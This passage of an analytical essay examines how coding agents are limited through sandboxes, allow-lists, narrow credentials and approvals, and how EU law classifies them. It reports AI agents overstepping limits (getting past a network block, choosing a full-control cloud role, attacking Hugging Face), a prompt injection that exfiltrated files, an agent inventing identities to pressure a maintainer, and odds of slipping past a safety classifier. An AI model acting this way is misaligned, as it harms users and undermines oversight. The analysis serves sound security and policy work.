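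If the incidents were mainly security failures, they bear little on optimisation and more on Drexler's other argument, that limits at a system's boundaries hold at any level of intelligence. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be separate, but they shared a package service, and the network block depended on that service having no unknown faults. As Drexler says, a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, but these agents found a way to share information with each other.

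## What does limit a coding agent in practice?

A coding agent that can't reach a company's customer database can't change it, however capable the model is and whatever habits it learned in training. The fourth premise of the case against boundedness is that deployed agents usually can reach such systems. Whoever deploys the agent decides this, so whether the premise is true can vary from company to company.

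### The principle of least privilege

Security engineers had a rule for limiting programs long before coding agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended the principle of least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, gives the example of an airline clerk who may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but can't print the whole passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request goes to a manager.

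The rule is mainly meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but it works equally well against bad intentions, which is useful when nobody can check an agent's objective. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that this holds whether the threat is a careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker.

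Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended starting from no access and listing what to permit. If an engineer leaves a needed permission off the list, the program stops working and somebody notices, whereas a missing prohibition leaves access open, perhaps for years.

The difficult part is knowing what the job requires. An airline knows what its clerks do, but a developer often can't tell in advance which library or file a repair will need. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the cloud version of Codex at first had no network access during a task. Users asked for more, partly because the agent might need software they had forgotten to install. OpenAI now lets them choose which sites the agent may contact in each project.

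### What each restriction removes and what it costs

**An isolated machine** keeps an agent from directly affecting the user's other files, accounts and systems. In the robot-planning study by Merler and colleagues, the agents worked in a sandboxed container with no network access. The simulator ran on a server outside the container, so an agent could send actions and see the results but couldn't read or alter the simulator's code. The researchers tried to break out themselves before relying on this arrangement.

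The separation lowered success rates in the ten hardest environments, which involved three-dimensional objects that slide, fall and collide. GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded 65% of the time there, compared with about 86% when the agent could read the simulator's source code. Isolation also rules out work on live systems, such as finding out why a cluster keeps crashing.

Products differ in how much of the agent they isolate. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's file tools and any connected services still run directly on the user's machine. A virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, can contain all of these. But it takes longer to start, and when Anthropic used one for Claude Cowork, customers complained that their security software could no longer monitor what was happening inside it.

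**A network allow-list** is a list of the sites an agent may contact. It blocks direct contact with every other site, which removes most ways to rent a server, send an email or publish a file. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud version had no internet access by default in May 2026. A user could permit chosen sites or a ready-made list of about 70 that programmers commonly need, and could limit the agent to requests that fetch information. GitHub (2025) gave its Copilot coding agent a similar restriction, which warns the developer whenever it blocks a request. An allow-list also restricts research on the open web, and finding out which sites a project depends on takes trial and error.

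An allow-list also permits more than it appears to. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own servers to work at all, so they were on its list. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could get the agent to upload a user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The list worked as designed, because the destination was approved. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as allowing everything the site can do, and checks that requests carry the session's own credential.

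**A narrow credential** removes most of what an agent could do with a full account. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works when Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud. The user's GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a limited one. A separate program attaches the real credential only after checking that the agent is changing just the agreed branch (a separate line of work on the code). Codex's cloud version uses secrets to set up the machine and deletes them before the agent starts.

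Someone has to create these narrow credentials, and if a job turns out to involve another system, it stops until someone creates credentials for that system. Letting the agent create them is risky. In one case at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automatic check blocked it.

**A cap on time or spending** prevents long chains of attempts and large bills. If a company limited a cloud account to $20, as the robot study did for model use, an agent renting two accelerators would run out of money within four hours, so it couldn't keep a copy of itself running for long. A cap doesn't prevent harm that takes a second, such as deleting a database, and it can end a long job just before it finishes.

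**Approval before consequential actions** blocks an action until a person agrees to it. As of June 2026, Codex on a user's own machine asked before editing files outside the project or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent has to wait for an answer, so it can't work unattended overnight, and the user has to keep responding to requests.

An agent in a sandbox needs fewer approvals because it can't do much harm. When Anthropic's own staff used the sandbox, it cut permission prompts by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability.

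**Replacing the shell with a few checked functions** limits an agent to what those functions can do. Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a developer permit named tools, block others and add new ones, so a bank could build its three-function assistant with the same harness that runs Claude Code. This is the firmest restriction for customer service, but it hinders programming the most because a programmer's agent has to run code to test it.

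### One assignment under three grants

Suppose a wholesaler sends invoices from a program its own developers wrote. The tax authority will soon accept only a new electronic format, so a developer asks a coding agent to update the program.

Under the first grant, the agent gets a copy of the code on an isolated machine, with made-up invoices for testing. It can rewrite the program, run the tests and hand back a proposed change. But it can't look up the official description of the format or install a library that produces it, so it has to rely on what the model learned in training or on files the developer supplies.

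The second grant adds the tax authority's website and a public registry of libraries. This is probably enough for nearly all the programming. It also means the isolated machine runs strangers' code, and the agent reads web pages that might contain hostile instructions.

Under the third grant, the agent uses the developer's full account, so it can test the new format on real customers' records, deploy the new version and check that the first invoices go through.

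| Outcome | Isolated copy | Copy and selected websites | Developer's full account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite and test the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install a new library | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the source code to an outsider | No | If an allowed site accepts uploads | Yes |
| Read real customers' records | No | No | If the developer can |
| Send invoices or delete old ones | No | No | If the developer can |
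| Put the new version into service | No | No | If the developer can |
| Rent servers in the company's name | No | No | If the developer can |
| Cause wrong invoices later through a fault in the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes the sandbox works and the allow-list contains no more than it should. It also leaves out the model's maker, which under all three grants receives the files the agent reads.

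The full account adds little to the programming, but it lets the agent finish the job without the developer, who would otherwise have to review the change, test it on real records and put it into service herself. This saves her time, but the company accepts that one mistake or one successful deception could affect every customer. Under the first two grants, an agent that tried to copy itself elsewhere would first need a fault in the sandbox, because it would have no account to rent a server with and no password to try on another machine.

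The last row is the same in every column because delivered code takes effect wherever someone runs it. In the robot study, the programs took effect after their agents had stopped. If the updated invoicing program prints the wrong bank account number, customers will send money to the wrong account, even if the agent never had a network connection.

The company can apply least privilege to the finished program too. It could keep the account number in a record that the invoicing program can't change, and have a second program check every invoice against that record before it goes out. This would catch a wrong account number but not a wrong tax calculation, so somebody still has to read the code and test it.

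Files the agent delivers can also affect the developer's machine. An agent that can write to the settings its harness loads at startup could change what the next session is allowed to do outside the sandbox. Codex makes several folders that hold such settings read-only by default. Anthropic's sandbox software protects some of these files, and its documentation tells users to block writes to the rest and review whatever stays writable.

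### Do people keep the restrictions in place?

User approval is the restriction that loses its effect fastest. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), published in August, reported 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

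An experiment described in the same announcement is stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier that now replaces most prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

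The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers working with a live database may be more careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify changing its default. But one would expect the decline during a session from anyone who has to answer the same kind of question fifty times. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions: users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. A company might therefore get more protection from asking about a few important steps, such as deploying a new version, than from asking about every command.

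The classifier is an improvement on tired people, but it isn't a firm boundary. If it misses 11% of dangerous commands and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten different routes has a 69% chance of getting at least one past it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which lowers the chance to about 30%, but the person who then decides may be approving by habit. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a classifier that recognises one dangerous route will probably recognise similar ones, but these figures show why Anthropic still recommends a sandbox for unattended work.

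Users also widen access deliberately. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a language interpreter such as Python, which gives nearly the same access. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with such rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission checks. The software company Gusto told Anthropic that constant permission prompts had been pushing its engineers towards this mode.

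These figures are close to what we would need to settle the access premise, but they don't include where the sessions ran. Anthropic advises people to skip the checks only inside a sandbox, and a developer who does this may be safer than one who approves everything on a laptop that stores passwords. So the figures show that many people remove the prompts, but not how many remove every limit.

Default settings matter because many people never change them, and in 2026 the two leading products had different defaults. Codex started with the network off and could write only in the current project. Claude Code started in an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviewed actions and the agent could read files outside the project folder without asking. Its sandbox was off until a developer or employer switched it on. So the access premise is closer to the truth for a new user of Claude Code than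 for a new user of Codex, even though both are coding agents with a shell. An employer can enforce stricter settings for everyone.

Companies have tended to give agents more access over time. Anthropic says that in the spring of 2025 it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. A year later such access was routine, because the agents had become more reliable and more useful. Giving more access is reasonable if failures become rarer faster than they become more damaging. If the chance of a serious failure falls from 1 in 1,000 jobs to 1 in 10,000, but the damage from each rises from €10,000 to €1 million, the average loss per job rises from €10 to €100.

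Even a company that wants tight limits can set them wrongly, as Anthropic did with the test machines it thought were offline. In Anthropic's experience, the most common weak point has been software it wrote itself. Standard sandboxing tools, which attackers have tested for years, held up in its products, but the program that enforced Cowork's allow-list failed. Claude Code also loaded a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a stranger's settings could run a command first. Anthropic has fixed both flaws. Such mistakes are a reason to use several restrictions at once. If passwords are also kept out of an agent's reach, an agent that gets past a faulty allow-list can't take them.

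### Can companies manage agents like human contractors?

A company that hires a freelance programmer often gives her the same powers as a coding agent with a full account. She can run any program, read the code and perhaps see customer records. Nobody calls her unbounded, and the company manages her with limited accounts, reviews of her work and a contract. On this view, coding agents raise no new problem, and organisations only have to apply their existing controls.

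Much of this is right. Least privilege applied to people as well as programs from the beginning, and Saltzer and Schroeder noted that contracts or barbed wire fences can provide some of the protection that computer controls do not. An experiment at Anthropic also supports the comparison. In February 2026, a researcher there tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 repeated trials. Anthropic said that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, and that only limits on files and network access would have prevented it.

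Technical limits are only part of how companies manage contractors. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) observed that such limits can't prevent people from doing "things that their job functions entitle them to do". To keep contractors from misusing the access their job requires, a company relies on references, the threat of a lawsuit and the contractor's wish to get paid and hired again. None of these works on a coding agent. The company can claim damages from the agent's maker, if the terms of service allow it, but the agent loses nothing by causing harm.

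Thousands of companies run the same model, so instructions that deceive an agent 24 times out of 25 at one company will probably work at many others with similar settings. A trick that deceives one human contractor may fail on the next programmer, who has different experience and is suspicious of different things. Agents also act faster than a supervisor can follow, and one developer may run several at once.

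Accountability is also harder. A contractor normally has her own account, so the records show what she did, but when an agent works through a developer's account, its actions are recorded under the developer's name. Saltzer and Schroeder called whatever receives permissions in a computer system a principal and treated it as the unit of accountability. Anthropic gives each Cowork session its own limited credential, which it can cancel without affecting the user's. The company is still considering whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions.

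In some respects, an agent is easier to restrict than a contractor. A person who has no company password still has a phone, a bank account and friends, and she remembers what she saw after the contract ends. An agent on an isolated machine has only what someone put there, and the company can delete the machine when the job is done. The company can also record every command and give the agent a new, smaller set of permissions for every task, which few freelancers would accept.

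## Do laws and policy proposals treat coding agents as narrow?

A company can decide for each task what a coding agent may access, but lawmakers have to categorise AI systems before anyone knows what the systems will be used for. The European Union already has stricter rules for general-purpose AI models than for specialised ones, and several proposals would restrict or ban general systems while permitting narrow ones. If a coding agent counts as narrow, its maker avoids most of these rules.

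Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced ones, must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

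The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can get access to a model and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some concerned the security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed training summary.

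### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, so a model sold only inside a programming tool can still qualify. Models used for research, development or prototyping before release are exempt.

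The definition includes no way to measure generality, so the European Commission added a simpler check in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission notes in a footnote that "text" includes code, so a model that produces only programs meets the second condition.

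The Commission chose computing power because companies can estimate it fairly easily, though it calls this measure "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is roughly the amount used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and a trillion-parameter model after about 17 billion.

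The guidelines allow for the check being wrong in either direction. A model over the threshold doesn't count if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model does count if it turns out to be general. Most of the Commission's examples of models too narrow to count took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold. The examples include models that only transcribe speech, increase image resolution, play chess, model the weather or generate music, but none that write programs.

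### Three coding products under the EU rules

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company trains its own general-purpose model further on programming and sells the result as a coding model, the coding model is therefore still the same general-purpose model, and the company has the same duties. The company could argue that the extra training left the model unable to do anything else competently, but that would be hard to show for GPT-5.3-Codex, which did as well as OpenAI's general model on office work.

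A company that retrains another company's model takes on duties of its own only if the change is large. The Commission's usual test is whether the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the retraining would have to exceed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Above that threshold, the company becomes a provider but has to document only its own changes. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider takes on the additional duties for such models.

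This rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, and in 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold. But computing power is a poor measure of how much retraining changes a model's behaviour. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. That training would have taken a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model.

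A small model trained only on code is harder to classify. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of code takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 10 trillion tokens, the model would be above the threshold and could avoid the label only if programming is a narrow set of tasks. Lawyers could argue that it is narrow because it is a single trade, like transcription, or that it is broad because programs can also plan a robot's movements or manage a company's orders, and coding agents have written programs that do both. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

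The last product is a coding agent that a start-up builds around a larger company's model. The larger company normally remains the provider of the model and keeps the duties that go with it. The start-up is the provider of an AI system, a separate legal category that covers the whole product. The label does matter for systems, because the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or border control, and whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends.

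According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidelines from May 2026 would determine what a provider intends its product for from the product's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents its product as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the product would count as high-risk. A start-up that offers its agent only for programming would probably avoid this classification, even if the agent could sort job applications just as well. If a customer uses it for hiring anyway, the duties can pass to the customer. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

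EU law therefore classifies the model by its abilities and the product mainly by its purpose. A coding agent can contain a general-purpose model and still be a specialised product.

### Newer guidance on agents

Judging by the list in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the European Commission had published no newer guidelines on which models are general-purpose by summer 2026. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate the model as having systemic risk. This lets the Commission consider the shell, which training compute doesn't measure.

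The Commission describes these views as "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reported that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position in April while officials were still assessing the new risks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that existing rules cover these risks in principle, but that tool use and planning over many steps make some of the risks worse.

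One recent rule applies to agents whatever their speciality. Mayer Brown reports that, under guidelines from July 2026, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Developers must build in this disclosure wherever contact with people is reasonably likely. In a British security test, an agent did the opposite by inventing several identities to pressure a software maintainer.

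The rules are less clear for models that a developer keeps to itself. Under the 2025 guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others. An AI company's internal coding agent might meet this test, because it helps maintain the systems that serve customers. But the exemption for research before release might also apply. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so this uncertainty affects some of the most important cases.

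### Proposals that would permit only narrow AI

The AI Act lets companies sell general-purpose models if they meet its requirements. Some people want much tighter limits because they believe a sufficiently capable general system could escape human control. Their proposals would still allow narrow AI, but they define it in different ways.

Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He recommends "Tool AI" instead, which can be very powerful but doesn't combine all three. His proposed rules become stricter with each of these properties that a system is strong in, and he would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP for now.

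A capable coding agent is strong in intelligence, and also in autonomy if it works for hours without supervision. Its classification then depends on its generality, and evidence on the range of today's agents' skills suggests that they are strong in that too. A developer could move the agent to a lower class by having it ask a person before every consequential step, but many customers buy coding agents to avoid having to approve each step.

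*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes prohibiting AI systems that have particular abilities, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of their environment. It would also prohibit "unbounded" systems, whose developers can't give a sound justification in advance for what the systems will and won't be able to do. Of the five bounds a system can have, the proposal mainly concerns the bound on competence, which the developer has to prove.

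Coding agents would have trouble complying with all three prohibitions. AI companies use them to write and debug training code, agents have broken out of test environments, and a developer can't list in advance everything a general model with a shell could do. The leading products wouldn't pass, though a small agent with a few fixed operations on an isolated machine might.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, restricts AI mainly by the computing power used to train it. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. As an exception, the treaty's governing body could permit larger training runs for narrow AI in particular fields, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, if it considers them safe. Programming isn't one of the examples, and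 an exception for it would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's restrictions on research into better AI algorithms, since coding agents already help with such research.

### A coding model with a "High" rating

OpenAI rates its models by what they can do, even when it sells them for a particular job. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels such as High and Critical for several fields. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model counts as High in that field if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by running whole attacks by itself against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting serious weaknesses automatically.

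OpenAI tested its models on professional-level hacking challenges, real weaknesses in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass the thresholds on all three, as GPT-5.2-Codex had been too inconsistent. OpenAI didn't consider this proof that the model had reached the High capability level, partly because the simulated network had no active defenders and was tidier than a real one. It applied the safeguards for High anyway because it couldn't rule that level out.

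OpenAI also tested GPT-5.3-Codex in biology and chemistry, and treated it as High there too, as it had with other models in the GPT-5 series. Like the other models in the comparison, it beat the median expert on questions about failed virology experiments, but all of them scored below the median expert on questions about errors in published lab procedures. OpenAI would have had little reason to run these tests if it had considered a coding model narrow.

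The label did have some influence. OpenAI said that tests of harmful conversations were a poor guide to the real-world risks of a model focused on coding. It also concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach the High level for AI self-improvement, even though OpenAI staff had used early versions to debug the model's own training. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can evidently help with AI research without reaching a threshold for dangerous self-improvement.

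### Field, capability or access?

Regulators could decide which systems face stricter rules based on the field a system works in, its measured capability or the access it has. The table is based on the assumptions that programming is a permitted field and that a general model is capable enough to trigger the stricter rules.

| System | Line by field | Line by capability | Line by access |
|---|---|---|---|
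| Dedicated translation system | Light rules | Light rules | Light rules |
| Banking assistant with three functions, on a capable general model | Light rules | Strict rules | Light rules |
| Coding agent on the same model, on an isolated machine | Light rules | Strict rules | Light rules |
| The same coding agent with a developer's full account | Light rules | Strict rules | Strict rules |
| Weaker coding agent with a developer's full account | Light rules | Light rules | Strict rules |

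A rule that draws the line by field is easy to understand and still allows useful work. A hospital that wants software to read scans doesn't need it to write programs, and if Drexler is right, a system trained only on scans would lack most dangerous abilities. The developer also knows the field before training starts, so nobody has to wait for test results to apply the rule.

But nearly every other field depends on software, so it isn't a field in the way that medicine is. A company could put a general model in a coding product and claim the lighter rules. Regulators could prevent this by leaving programming off the list of permitted fields, but that would restrict some of the most popular AI products. They could instead require developers to train the model only on programming, but that would rule out the general models that make those products good.

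A threshold based on capability would cover such a model whatever its developer called it. The main objection is that tests can miss what a model can do, for instance when it refuses to continue, as some models did in RepliBench. Tests also come after at least some of the training, when the developer may already be using the model internally.

Companies can estimate computing power before training, which is one reason both the EU and MIRI use it. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it would have to keep doing so.

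Capability rules can also impose the same duties on a company however carefully people deploy its model. Under the EU guidelines, a provider can't get a model out of the systemic-risk category by citing its safeguards. This makes sense for a model that thousands of other companies will connect to their own systems, but it gives those companies no reason to limit what the model can access.

Laws could distinguish agents by what they can access. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents as they work across different systems. Such a rule might require companies to keep live passwords away from coding agents, or to get a person's approval before an agent changes a system that customers use. These restrictions would still be useful if a company switched to a more capable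 model.

However, they would be much harder to enforce. A regulator can examine a model once, but every customer connects it to different accounts and can widen its permissions at any time, as many Claude Code users have done. Regulators could reduce the number of deployments to inspect by concentrating on companies that use the most capable models, but they would still have little control over someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home with a shell and a network connection.
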